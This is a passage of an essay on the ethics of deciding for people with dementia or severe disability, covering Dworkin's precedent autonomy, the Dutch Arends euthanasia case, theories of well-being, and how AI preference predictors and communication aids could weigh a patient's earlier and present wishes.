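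Developers may also learn less from the safe harbour than they hope. Researchers can score a predicted choice against what a competent person says, but there is no agreed list of best interests to use in the same way. They could measure whether the software made decisions faster and more consistent without learning whether those decisions were better for patients. If a hospital used the same program for both purposes, a tired doctor might read "most patients like her would refuse" as "she refuses".

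## Which wishes count when earlier and present wishes conflict?

An unconscious patient has no present wishes, so her relatives and doctors can rely only on her earlier ones. Lawyers first developed advance directives and substituted judgment for such patients, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But someone with dementia may be awake, cheerful and fond of things she would once have despised, so her present wishes can conflict with her earlier ones.

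The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no particular order, and he called her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks readers to suppose that years earlier, with full capacity, Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In his scenario, she then catches pneumonia, which is easy to treat but will kill her without treatment. Dworkin thinks her doctors should follow the directive and let her die, according to the summary in *Dementia, identity and the role of friends* (Cowley, 2018).

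### Why Dworkin sides with the earlier wish

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues from both autonomy and welfare. He compares two explanations of why we let people make decisions that seem bad for them.

On the evidentiary view, we respect people's choices because they usually know their own interests better than others do. This gives Margo's directive little support, since people are poor judges of what will be good for them in a condition they have never experienced. It gives her present wishes little support either, because serious dementia makes her a poor judge of her interests now. Dworkin rejects this view because we also respect choices that people don't believe are good for them. We let people smoke even if they wish they didn't, and we let a patient give up a treatment so that someone else can have it.

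He prefers the integrity view, which holds that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Autonomy in this sense depends on a general ability to do so over time, whereas doctors assess capacity separately for each decision. A person with mild dementia may still have the general ability if her choices are fairly stable and fit the life she has led. A person whose demands contradict each other from day to day has lost it, however firmly she makes each one.

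Margo's directive was a decision about how her whole life should go, including how it should end. She made it while she could still direct her life, and she can no longer replace it with another decision of the same kind. Dworkin therefore thinks it still binds her doctors, and he calls this authority precedent autonomy.

Dworkin argues that an earlier decision can override a present plea. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is competent when he begs, his doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his mind. But if the accident that caused the bleeding has also left him temporarily deranged, and he will be appalled by the transfusion once he recovers, Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would violate his autonomy.

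Dworkin argues that the deranged man's plea fails because he is in no state to revise his earlier decision. His future regret doesn't decide the matter, since Dworkin thinks doctors should give blood to a man of sound mind who begs for it, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow.

This reply shows that future regret isn't enough to override a plea from someone with capacity. But it doesn't show, as Dworkin needs it to, that a lack of capacity is enough to override a plea when there will be no regret. The deranged man will recover and have to live with what his doctors did. Margo won't recover from her dementia, so she will never be appalled that her doctors cured her pneumonia.

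Dworkin's argument from welfare rests on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are in having what one values come about, whether or not one experiences it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who wants his wooden boat to survive. It makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies.

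Dworkin holds that critical interests matter more than experiential ones, and that people keep their critical interests after they can no longer understand them. If Margo cared deeply about not ending her life in dementia, she still has that interest while she is happily painting. On his account, respecting her autonomy and doing what is best for her lead to the same decision.

Dworkin admits that his view has "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment that she refused in her directive, respecting her autonomy means denying her plea. He allows that her doctors may be unable to deny it, or may have other good reasons to treat her, but he thinks that treating her would still violate her autonomy.

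### Dresser on the patient's present interests

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejects Dworkin's premise that Margo's earlier interests should still govern her care. A surrogate can only affect how Margo's life goes from now on. It may be sad that she didn't get the ending she hoped for, but letting her die won't change the past. Dresser argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

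Dworkin's defenders can reply with the example of the sailor, whose friends do something for him by saving his boat after he has died. This shows that past interests can count for something. But saving the boat harms nobody, while following Margo's directive would lead to a contented woman's death. Her earlier interest would have to count for much more than the sailor's to justify that.

Wijsbek and Nys (2022) add in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia* that Margo never rejected her old values. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who contrasts dementia with the conversion of Saul, the persecutor of Christians who became St Paul. Saul's values stopped determining Paul's interests because Paul had revoked them. A person with advanced dementia can't revoke her values, so den Hartogh thinks they still determine her interests even though she has lost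 sight of them.

Yet people often lose an interest without deciding to give it up. A man who was once devoted to his football club may gradually stop thinking about it, and it would be odd to buy him a season ticket for the sake of his younger self. A defender of Dworkin can reply that the man could have asked himself at any time whether the club still mattered, whereas dementia took that ability from Margo. Much of the disagreement with Dresser is about whether this difference is enough for Margo's old values to remain binding.

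Dresser also objects that when Margo signed, she didn't know what her life with dementia would be like. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* defends Dworkin by arguing that people constantly make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and that disregarding Margo's for that reason would be paternalistic. Wijsbek and Nys point out that people can learn a good deal about dementia from relatives who have it. They also note that some people fear the contentment itself. Den Hartogh writes that being happy with the *Teletubbies*, a television programme for toddlers, would be the culmination of the horror.

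This is a good answer for people like den Hartogh, who have pictured themselves happy and still refuse. It does not help with a directive from someone who refused treatment only because she assumed dementia would be miserable. If she turns out to be happy, her reason for refusing no longer applies. A surrogate would need to know which of these reasons Margo had, which a signed form may not record.

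### Jaworska on the capacity to value

Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, rejects two other premises of Dworkin's argument. Dworkin assumes that people with dementia like Margo's can no longer form critical interests and are no longer capable of autonomy. Jaworska thinks many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, which is more than wanting them.

Someone can want another biscuit without thinking it matters whether she gets one, but if she cares about her family, she thinks it matters what happens to them. Packard's *Marginal agents* reports Jaworska's view that caring about something helps a person keep a conception of who she is.

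Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can destroy a person's ability to act on her values before it destroys her ability to value things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who once valued independence above everything and refused in advance to have her life prolonged if she developed the disease. In its middle stages she no longer cares about independence, but she is still attached to her family. Her memory is too poor for her to work out how to act on that attachment.

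On Dworkin's view, the woman's earlier refusal governs because she can no longer run her own life. Jaworska thinks the woman's attachment to her family gives her present wishes authority, and that her surrogate should help her act on them.

Dworkin could reply that running one's life includes working out what one's values require, so a surrogate who does all of that for her is running her life. Jaworska's defenders might point to the man with ALS, who is no less autonomous for needing a machine to speak. The comparison is limited, because his BCI carries out decisions he has already made, while her surrogate would have to make some decisions for her.

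Even if Jaworska is right, her argument may not apply to Margo, who could enjoy painting without thinking that it matters. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets a lower threshold. She argues that controlling one's experience by making choices is an important part of autonomy, so Margo's present choices deserve protection as long as she can make any. A defender of Dworkin can accept that these choices deserve some protection and still hold that a decision based on a person's values matters far more.

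### Whether she is still the same person

Dworkin assumes that the woman who signed the directive and the woman who now has pneumonia are the same person, and he says he would have to abandon many of his arguments if they weren't. Some philosophers think a person survives only while enough memories, intentions and character traits connect her earlier and later life. On this view, if dementia destroys those connections, Margo's directive is one woman's instruction to let another die. Dresser has also used this argument.

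Wijsbek and Nys attribute to Derek Parfit a simple version of this theory, in which a later person is the same as an earlier one only if strong psychological connections link them directly. Parfit's own account also allows overlapping chains of connections. Margo on Tuesday has much in common with Margo on Monday, and so on back to the day she signed her directive, even if she remembers nothing of that day. So she might remain the same person through gradual dementia. But Parfit thought that identity matters less than the psychological connections themselves, so on his view, showing that she is the same person would not settle how much authority her directive has.

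David DeGrazia questions a different assumption, that we are essentially persons, meaning beings with abilities such as reasoning and self-awareness. If we are essentially something simpler, such as a conscious mind, we can lose those abilities and still exist. Wijsbek and Nys think we are essentially living human beings. On their view, a woman with severe dementia may no longer be a person in the philosophical sense but is still the same individual who signed the directive.

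They also point out that, on the psychological theory, a new human being would come into existence whenever someone's dementia became severe enough. If this happened to a married woman, her husband would be a widower while he sat at her bedside, and her savings would belong to someone who no longer existed. Few people believe this, which is a good reason to think that she survives.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the directive could have authority even if the Margo who wrote it no longer exists. If the present Margo is a different person, she has rights of her own, and nobody else's directive can override them. But if she is no longer a person, they think the earlier Margo has "something like a property right" over her, much as people may decide what happens to their bodies after death. The comparison is weak because Margo still enjoys her days and, unlike a corpse, has something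 to lose.

### If she is the same person but only weakly connected

Jeff McMahan accepts that someone can remain the same individual through severe dementia, but he doesn't think this settles which interests should prevail. He argues that prudential concern, the special concern people usually have for their own future, should be weaker when their psychological connections to that future are weaker. He calls the resulting interests time-relative, because their strength depends on how closely a person at one time is connected to herself at another.

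As a rough illustration, suppose the strength of a person's interest in a future good is the good's value multiplied by her degree of connection, from 0 to 1, to the later self who would receive it. If a year of life is worth 10 and the connection is 0.2, the interest's strength is only 2. The healthy woman who signed the directive therefore had less self-interested reason to care what would happen to Margo than she probably thought.

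This seems to favour the present Margo, but the discount also applies to her own future. If she remembers little from one month to the next and makes no plans, she is only weakly connected to herself a year from now, so her interest in living that long is weak. Her interest in not being in pain today keeps its full strength because it concerns her as she is now.

McMahan concludes that if the patient is no longer a person, her earlier interests should take priority because they belong to a longer, more unified part of her life, when she was rational and autonomous. He also doubts that someone with severe dementia has a strong interest in continuing to live. Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, objects that a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, while the present patient stands to lose her existence.

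Jaworska's reply is more convincing for a patient who still looks forward to things than for one who responds only to the present moment. The strength of the earlier wish also matters. A refusal based on a lifelong conviction should count for more than that of the woman in Jaworska's example, who just didn't want to complicate her dealings with relatives she never much liked.

DeGrazia suggests that a person can have more reason to care about her later self if she sees that later stage as a true part of her life story. Jaworska objects that people can't create prudential concern by choice. Writing a stranger into his autobiography would not give a man a stake in the stranger's future.

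If the earlier and present selves are the same person but only weakly connected, the directive still counts, though it might be void if another person had signed it. But the earlier wishes don't automatically take priority, and a surrogate has to compare what the earlier and present selves each stand to lose.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

In April 2016 Marinou Arends, a Dutch geriatrician, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Wijsbek and Nys call her Mrs Cornel, a pseudonym. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and Mrs Cornel was determined to avoid the same fate.

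In 2012 she signed a directive asking for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still partly competent. In 2015 she revised it to ask for euthanasia "when I myself think the time is ripe" (translated by the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which review every case Dutch doctors report). By the time she entered the nursing home, she could no longer make that judgment.

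Mrs Cornel's present wishes were hard to interpret. She cried often, banged on doors at night looking for her husband, and told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But several times, when someone discussed dying with her, she answered that it was too soon and things weren't that bad yet. Arends asked her three times whether she should help her die, and Mrs Cornel never said yes. According to Arends, she no longer understood the word "euthanasia".

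Two independent doctors agreed with Arends that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that euthanasia would be lawful. On the day, Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and later injected more. When Arends began to inject the drug that would put her into a coma, Mrs Cornel sat up. Her family held her while Arends gave her the rest.

Arends's report described physical resistance, but she thought the movement was a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed. It might instead have been a reaction to the needle or an attempt to make her stop. The review committee thought Arends should have stopped to consider these possibilities. Although Mrs Cornel couldn't decide about euthanasia, she might still have been able to decide that she didn't want a needle in her arm.

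The committee also found the directive ambiguous, because Mrs Cornel seemed to expect to ask for euthanasia herself when the time came. It concluded that Arends should have erred on the side of caution. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning.

Prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. The District Court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019. According to Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, the judges read the directive alongside Mrs Cornel's conversations with her doctors and family, and thought it clear that she wanted euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home. They also held that Arends didn't have to seek confirmation from someone who couldn't understand the question.

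The prosecutors didn't appeal. The procurator general, an official at the Supreme Court, took the case there to clarify the law, so the outcome could no longer affect Arends, as the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* explains. In April 2020 the judges upheld the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary ruling. The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) gave these main reasons:

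- A doctor may act on a written request if the patient specifically asked for euthanasia in the event that advanced dementia left her unable to express her will.
- The doctor may interpret the request in the light of other circumstances as well as its wording.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. Dementia can cause such suffering without any other illness.
- Her behaviour or words may rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition isn't the one she described in her request.
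- The doctor may sedate her beforehand if she might behave unpredictably.

Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, notes that once a patient can no longer form a will about euthanasia, a statement that conflicts with her earlier request doesn't automatically withdraw it. The doctor has to weigh her words as evidence about her condition. On this point the judges came close to Dworkin's view.

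Asscher and van de Vathorst explain that Dutch law allows euthanasia on an advance directive only when the patient's earlier and present interests agree. A patient who is happy and not suffering can't qualify, whatever she wrote earlier, so Dutch doctors could not give Margo euthanasia. Asscher and van de Vathorst would go further than the law and follow the directive even if the patient didn't seem to be suffering.

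The ruling therefore doesn't settle the dispute over Margo. Another difference is that Margo's imagined directive refuses treatment, whereas Mrs Cornel asked a doctor to end her life. Wijsbek and Nys think this matters because treating someone against her will violates her autonomy, while declining to kill her does not. A doctor who accepts this distinction could withhold Margo's antibiotics but refuse to give her a lethal injection.

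Buijsen criticises the judges for deciding the case without discussing the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The review committees nevertheless relaxed their guidance later in 2020, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020). Dutch doctors reported 947 cases of euthanasia for people with dementia from 2012 to 2019, of which only 14 relied on a written directive.

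### Which self an assistant represents

Suppose Margo's family wants an AI to help speak for her. A model trained on her old letters would represent her wishes from when she signed the directive, and it might predict that she would refuse antibiotics. A decoder that interprets her present gestures, expressions and few words would represent her wishes now, and it might indicate that she wants to go on painting. Both could be accurate, so better accuracy wouldn't remove the conflict.

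The philosophers would use these two sources differently:

| View | Old letters | Present signals |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Can reveal an earlier decision or her critical interests, which take priority | Guide her comfort where they don't conflict with those interests |
| Dresser | Can help others understand what she wants now | Take priority while she can still enjoy her life |
| Jaworska | Matter most once she can no longer value anything | Have authority if they express something she values |
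| McMahan | Count according to the strength of her earlier interests, and usually win if she is no longer a person | Count fully for comfort today, but less for survival |

Dworkin would limit the model's authority, because he says that precedent autonomy requires evidence that the patient actually made a decision about the circumstances she is now in. It isn't enough that refusing treatment would fit her former habits. If the model found a letter in which Margo had made such a decision, the letter would count as that evidence, but a prediction based on the general pattern of her life would only be evidence of her best interests.

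A designer could combine the two sources by using the letters to set the decoder's language-model prior, but the letters could then outweigh the person's present wishes. For example, a woman may have mocked religion in her letters all her life but now enjoy the singing at her nursing home's Sunday service. Suppose the prior from her letters makes "Leave me here" nine times as likely as "Take me to the service", while her gestures favour the service by 4 to 1. Combining them gives odds of 9 to 4 for staying, so the assistant assigns a 69% probability to her wanting to stay and says "Leave me here" in her voice.

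If her signal weakened, the letters would have even more influence. This resembles Dworkin's rule, under which the earlier self's wishes govern once the present self has lost the capacity for autonomy, but signal strength doesn't measure that capacity. A man with ALS may have a faint signal and a sound mind, while a woman with advanced dementia may show clearly that she wants to hear the singing.

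Designers could instead set the balance themselves:

P(she wants to go) = w × estimate from letters + (1 − w) × estimate from present signals

If the letters suggest a 10% chance that she wants to go and her present signals suggest 80%, a weight of 0.3 on the letters gives 59%, and she goes. A weight of 0.6 gives 38%, and she stays. Only the weight differs, so whoever chooses it sides with either her earlier or her present self.

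Engineers often choose such weights by testing which setting is most accurate, but here they would first have to decide what counts as a correct answer. The letters will probably get more weight if the engineers score the assistant against what she said before her illness, and the present signals will if they score it against what visibly pleases her now. A system with no explicit weight can also favour one set of wishes, for example because its designers trained it on forty years of letters and only three weeks of recordings.

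A better design would keep the estimates of her earlier and present wishes separate and label them. Her daughter could then see that her mother would once have avoided the service but seems to want to go today. The daughter might follow the present wish about Sunday's singing but give her mother's earlier wishes more weight in a decision about a ventilator. On Jaworska's view, she would also need to know whether her mother values the service or just likes the tunes, and a decoder trained to detect enjoyment couldn't distinguish the two.

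## Does it benefit a person to get what a model infers she wants?

Suppose Ruth, an 84-year-old widow with dementia, lives in her own house with daily help. She is lonely and often frightened after dark. A nearby care home has singing, a garden and company, and on trial visits she joins in and laughs. When her son asks if she would like to live there, she usually says she is staying put. She was once a very private woman who hoped to die in her own house, though she has forgotten that. A model that analyses her face, voice and movements during the visits estimates an 80% chance that she wants to live at the care home.

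Even if the model is right, moving might not be good for her, because people often want things that turn out badly for them. Her son also has to consider how much say she should have and how far her earlier wishes bind him, but those questions are separate from what would benefit her. Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a life go well for the person living it:

- Hedonism: only pleasure is good for her in itself, and only pain is bad. Ruth should move if her days would be more pleasant there, whatever she wants.
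- Desire theory: what is good for her is getting what she wants. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, explains that for most desire theorists, satisfying a stronger desire is a greater benefit.
- Objective-list theory: some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

If Ruth wanted to leave, would be happier at the care home and would make friends there, all three theories would favour the move. They could still disagree about how well she was doing once she settled in. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes Mr Amato, a man with Alzheimer's disease who has made friends in his care home and walks around its common areas half undressed. He doesn't mind, but he used to think privacy was essential to a dignified life. Neither a hedonist nor a desire theorist who counts only present desires would think this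 harms him. If dignity belongs on the objective list, he is worse off even though he is content.

A pure objective-list theory has the opposite problem, because it can imply that a miserable person is doing well as long as she has the right things in her life. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (Hawkins, 2014) describes hybrid theories that avoid this by holding that a person benefits when she enjoys or appreciates something worthwhile. Friends at the care home would be good for Ruth if she enjoyed their company, but calm from a sedative might benefit her little.

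To a hedonist, the model's estimate matters only as evidence of what Ruth would enjoy. It may be quite good evidence, because a model that learns from laughter and smiles may be measuring enjoyment, whatever its designers call the output. A desire theorist would need more evidence that she wants to live there.

### Which desires count

Ruth wants to stay in her house, but she also wants company. Suppose her desire to stay has a strength of 8, but she feels it for only an hour a day, when someone mentions moving. Her desire for company has a strength of 4 and lasts for six hours every evening. If only strength matters, staying would benefit her more, by 8 to 4. If we multiply strength by duration, company would benefit her more, by 24 to 8. Heathwood reports that desire theorists disagree about whether duration matters, so even a model that measured both desires perfectly could leave open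 which choice would benefit her more.

The second calculation also assumes that a desire exists only while Ruth feels it. Most people would say that a father still wants his daughter to be safe while he is asleep. If both of Ruth's desires persist all day, whether or not she feels them, staying again comes out better.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a much stricter view, on which satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she is aware, at the same time, that she has the desire and that it is satisfied. On this view, satisfying a desire that the model detects but Ruth never notices would not benefit her. This fits the idea that a benefit should make some difference to the person who receives it. But the requirement may be too demanding for people with dementia, who can enjoy company without being able to form the thought that they wanted it.

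It is also unclear whether the model has detected a desire at all. Ruth might be attracted to life at the care home, in the way someone looks forward to a holiday. She might just tend to go along with friendly people. Or she might have no wish to live there yet but be likely to develop one after a few weeks. All three could produce the same behaviour on a visit and the same 80%. Some desire theorists think that only genuine attraction matters for welfare, because a person can be disposed to do something that doesn't appeal to her.

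If Ruth would come to love the place, that is still a reason to move her. Hawkins gives the example of someone who thinks dancing is silly but would love it if he tried. Taking it up is a good choice for him now, although dancing won't be good for him in itself until he starts to like it. Ruth's son would be relying on a prediction of what she will enjoy, and he could test it with a month's trial stay.

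### Desires the person has forgotten

Most people don't think they benefit from satisfying desires they have given up. In Franklin-Hall's example, a six-year-old wants to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday but no longer wants to by the time he turns fifty. Ruth's case is different because she forgot that she wanted to die in her own house without ever changing her mind about it.

Hawkins thinks that makes no difference to her welfare. Hawkins imagines Rupina, who is much like Margo but also tells her carers that she is afraid of dying. Before her dementia, Rupina refused all future life-saving treatment because she disliked the thought of her life ending with a period of dementia. Hawkins argues that antibiotics would now be best for Rupina, but she takes no position on whether the doctors should follow the refusal.

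Her argument depends on what she calls the non-alienness principle, which holds that something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if that person responds positively to it then, or would if aware of it. The response can be a feeling or an approving thought. Things a person dislikes can still be useful to her. Broccoli, for example, is useful to a child who hates it but needs to be healthy to turn cartwheels.

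On this principle, past desires matter only as predictors of how a person will respond now. A former music teacher with dementia may have forgotten that she ever played the piano, but find playing deeply satisfying when someone sits her down at one. Playing is good for her because of that present response. Ruth's old letters might likewise help her son guess that she would enjoy a quiet room. If she turned out not to care about having one, giving it to her because she once wanted it would not in itself benefit her.

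The principle is plausible partly because philosophers with very different theories seem to accept it. Desire theorists worry about people who get what they always wanted and find no value in it, and hybrid theories require a positive response. Someone who thinks the shape of a whole life matters could object that a fitting end might be good for Rupina without being good for her at any particular time. Hawkins replies that even goods of this kind benefit a person at particular times. For example, a woman who wants a life of devotion to her family starts to benefit once she has been devoted for long enough. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that such a good lapses when she forgets about it, a claim that depends on the principle itself.

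Like den Hartogh, Franklin-Hall thinks a value can still affect a person's interests if she lost it without being able to revise it. Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia, is happily giving away heirlooms she used to think should stay in the family. If she can no longer understand why they mattered to her, Franklin-Hall thinks both her old wish and her present pleasure in giving count.

This avoids an odd result of Jaworska's view, on which a person's old values matter only once she can no longer care about anything. Suppose that at 85 Ms Bell still cares about pleasing people, but at 88 she can no longer care about anything. On Jaworska's view, keeping the heirlooms in the family would not benefit her at 85 but would benefit her again at 88.

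Franklin-Hall thinks some old values stop counting. Ruth's wish for privacy, for example, has lapsed if she wanted it only because crowds exhausted her and they no longer do. But it may still count if she wanted people to respect her privacy for as long as she lived.

Franklin-Hall's best example is a writer with dementia who has forgotten his last book. Destroying the manuscript seems to harm him, but it is less clear that this makes his life worse for him now, and Franklin-Hall is willing to call these interests something other than welfare. That brings the two views closer, since Hawkins is concerned only with welfare. Ruth's son could accept that her old wish for privacy gives him a reason to ask for a private room, without believing she would be worse off in a shared one.

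### Asking a clear-headed adviser

Some desires rest on mistakes. Ruth may want to stay in her house because she expects her husband home for supper, though he died years ago. Staying won't give her what she hopes for. Most desire theorists therefore hold that a person benefits from getting what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly.

Even well-informed people can be wrong about what will suit them. Hawkins recounts Peter Railton's example of Beth, a happy accountant who wants above all to be a writer, then discovers that a writer's life doesn't suit her. Examples like this led some philosophers to define what is good for a person by what she would want if she were fully informed and fully rational. In Railton's version, what is good for Beth depends on what a fully informed Beth would want the actual Beth to do.

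Treating a clear-headed Ruth as an adviser avoids the mistake of giving the actual Ruth what the clear-headed Ruth would want for herself. The clear-headed Ruth would probably want difficult novels, but she wouldn't recommend them if she knew that the actual Ruth could no longer follow a plot. She might recommend singing instead.

The adviser would have to know what each possible life would be like for Ruth, and one mind probably could not hold all of this. Dementia makes the problem worse, because the adviser may have to be confused herself to know what confusion feels like, but she has to think clearly to give good advice.

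A clear-headed Ruth might also care about the wrong things. The philosopher Connie Rosati has explored the idea that something can be good for a person only if she is able to care about it. A clear-headed Ruth might be so embarrassed by the sing-alongs that she would rather the actual Ruth stayed at home, where she would keep her dignity but have nobody to talk to. If the actual Ruth can no longer care about that kind of dignity, it is hard to see why her clear-headed self's advice would show what is good for her. Railton himself thought an idea of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if it couldn't engage her.

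A defender could say that a good adviser would consider what Ruth can respond to. That is sensible, but what benefits Ruth would then depend mostly on her present responses. The adviser would still be useful for correcting factual mistakes and comparing the present with the future, since she would know that Ruth's husband is dead and that the fear at night will probably get worse.

Franklin-Hall proposes a less idealised adviser, the person as she was just before the illness. We imagine her watching her present self and empathising with what that self cares about. Then we ask what she would want if she were about to take her present self's place, which gives her a personal stake in the answer. Franklin-Hall admits that this gives some priority to the earlier perspective, because only the unimpaired person can consider both.

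Engineers could ask a language model trained on Ruth's letters to play this adviser. The letters might show how she used to judge other people with dementia, but they could not show the most important part of the exercise, which is how much spending time with her present self would have changed her mind.

### Adaptation and the disability paradox

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms it in response to limited options. If nobody visits Ruth at the care home, she may stop wanting visitors. She may have adjusted well and come to enjoy other things, or she may have given up. A model that learned only from her behaviour there could infer that she prefers to be alone.

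People with severe disabilities often say their lives are good, although outsiders expect them to be miserable. Researchers call this the disability paradox. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) studied it in people with locked-in syndrome, whose thinking is intact. They invited 168 members of a French patient association to answer a questionnaire with a helper. Ninety-one (54%) replied, and 65 gave complete enough answers for the main analysis. They had been locked in for a median of eight years.

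Participants rated their well-being from −5, for the worst period of their lives, to +5, for the best period before they became locked in. Anchoring the scale in each person's own memories made it less likely that they would compare themselves only with other disabled people. Bruno and colleagues classed anyone at 0 or above as happy:

- 47 of the 65 (72%) were happy, with a median rating of +3.
- 18 (28%) were unhappy, with a median of −4.
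- 58% did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped.
- Four of the 59 who answered the question about euthanasia (7%) wished for it.

Because of the missing answers, the share of invited people who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone left out was unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. The 26 people who replied but weren't included had less education and more pain than the rest, so the 72% is probably too high. Helpers may also have influenced some answers. About half of the participants had recovered some speech, and a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, points out that the survey couldn't include people who are unable to communicate at all.

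People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, which may have been because they adapted or because unhappy patients died sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study that questioned 39 locked-in patients in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life. This counts a little against deaths being the whole explanation, though the study included only patients who survived to 2013.

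Healthy people tend to expect life with locked-in syndrome to be much worse than patients report. In *A european survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues* (Demertzi, Jox and colleagues, 2014), 59% of respondents thought that being locked in for a long time was worse for the patient than being in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. Caregivers and relatives also underestimate patients' quality of life, according to *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023). A preference predictor trained on healthy people's answers would learn these expectations and could poorly predict how a woman would feel after eight years of being locked in.

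Knowing that someone is happy doesn't settle what treatment she wants, either. Only half of the happy respondents in the French survey wanted resuscitation. A doctor would often be wrong to assume that a locked-in patient is miserable, or that a happy one wants her heart restarted. Bruno and colleagues suggest that newly locked-in patients who ask to die should wait until their well-being has stabilized, which may take up to a year.

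People disagree about whether adaptation makes a life good. A participant in the Practical Ethics discussion argued that adaptation can lead people to accept very bad lives, so how they feel can't be all that matters. Another replied that this is circular, because it assumes that a life can be bad for someone who doesn't experience it as bad. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses adaptation to prove that subjective theories are false. But someone with independent reasons for valuing friendship could still think that a contented person without friends is missing something.

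Ruth's carers don't have to settle this dispute before they act. If she has stopped asking for visitors, they can invite a friend and see how she responds. If she enjoys the visit, her silence was a poor sign of what would be good for her. If she is bored or upset over several visits, she may have changed.

Adaptation also makes it hard to choose for Ruth by predicting whether she will approve later. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes self-reinforcing preferences, where a person becomes more likely to prefer an option after choosing it. Ruth might grow fond of the care home if she moves and more attached to her house if she stays. A model could then correctly predict that she would be glad of whichever choice was made. Her son would still need to work out which life would be better for her, for example by comparing how often she would be lonely or afraid in each.

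### People who never had capacity

Ruth's son can at least ask what she used to want. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities have never been able to make major decisions, so they have no earlier competent wishes for a model to learn from.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* considers whether a model could use a child's future preferences. Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure, refused a transplant, later changed her mind, and at 18 said she was glad she had. If a model could have predicted this, the prediction would have been some evidence about what was best for her. It would not have been her decision, because an adult who doesn't yet exist can't have authority over the child. The evidence would also be lopsided, because if Hannah had died after refusing, nobody could have asked whether she stood by her choice.

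For a child who will never have capacity, a model would have to base its predictions on people of a similar age and background who do have it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* argues that this would probably be inappropriate. Nobody could check the prediction against the child's competent view, and no capable adult was once in the same position. Living with a severe impairment probably also changes what a person values. A model might predict that a typical 17-year-old would want to leave home and study, but that is little evidence of what a young man who relies on familiar carers and has never learned to read would want.

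Imagining this young man without his disability doesn't help much. He would have had a different education, different friendships and probably different ambitions, whereas a clear-headed Ruth is at least based on someone who existed.

A more modest model could predict the preferences he will actually have in the future. If he resists an operation, for example, his doctors could use it to predict whether he would later be distressed that he hadn't had it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* mentions this possibility but would give such predictions no formal role, because his later preferences wouldn't be autonomous. That is a good reason not to treat them as substituted judgment, but a weaker reason to leave them out of a best-interests decision, where distress matters whether or not he has capacity. Carers could also check such a prediction later by watching how he gets on.

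Hawkins's principle applies to the young man as it does to Ruth, since it doesn't depend on an earlier self. Hawkins considers someone born with such severe impairments that she can't understand declarations of love. If she can feel loved through hugs and affectionate looks, love can still be good for her. For the young man, that means finding out which kinds of affection and company he responds to, and structured preference assessments can help. The assessments can't settle whether he should have the operation, because he has no experience of living with its results. His doctors and family would have to judge how much pain it would cause, what it would let him do, and whether he would enjoy doing it.

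## What goes wrong when an assistant acts on wishes it attributes to its user?

Helen, an invented user, is a retired headteacher with ALS. She can't speak, so she types with her eyes, and her communication aid offers whole sentences for her to accept or change. It speaks the final version in a clone of her old voice and learns from each sentence she accepts. At first she changes about one suggestion in five. When a cousin asks to visit and the aid offers "I'd love to see you", she changes it to "Come if you must, but leave the dog." After a year the aid suggests remarks like that by itself.

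Later Helen develops frontotemporal dementia (FTD), which damages judgement, behaviour and language, often before it affects memory. She types less, rarely starts a conversation and accepts almost every suggestion on the screen. The aid still produces dry, well-phrased sentences, and her son Mark, who phones every Sunday, thinks she is doing well.

### How often ALS and dementia overlap

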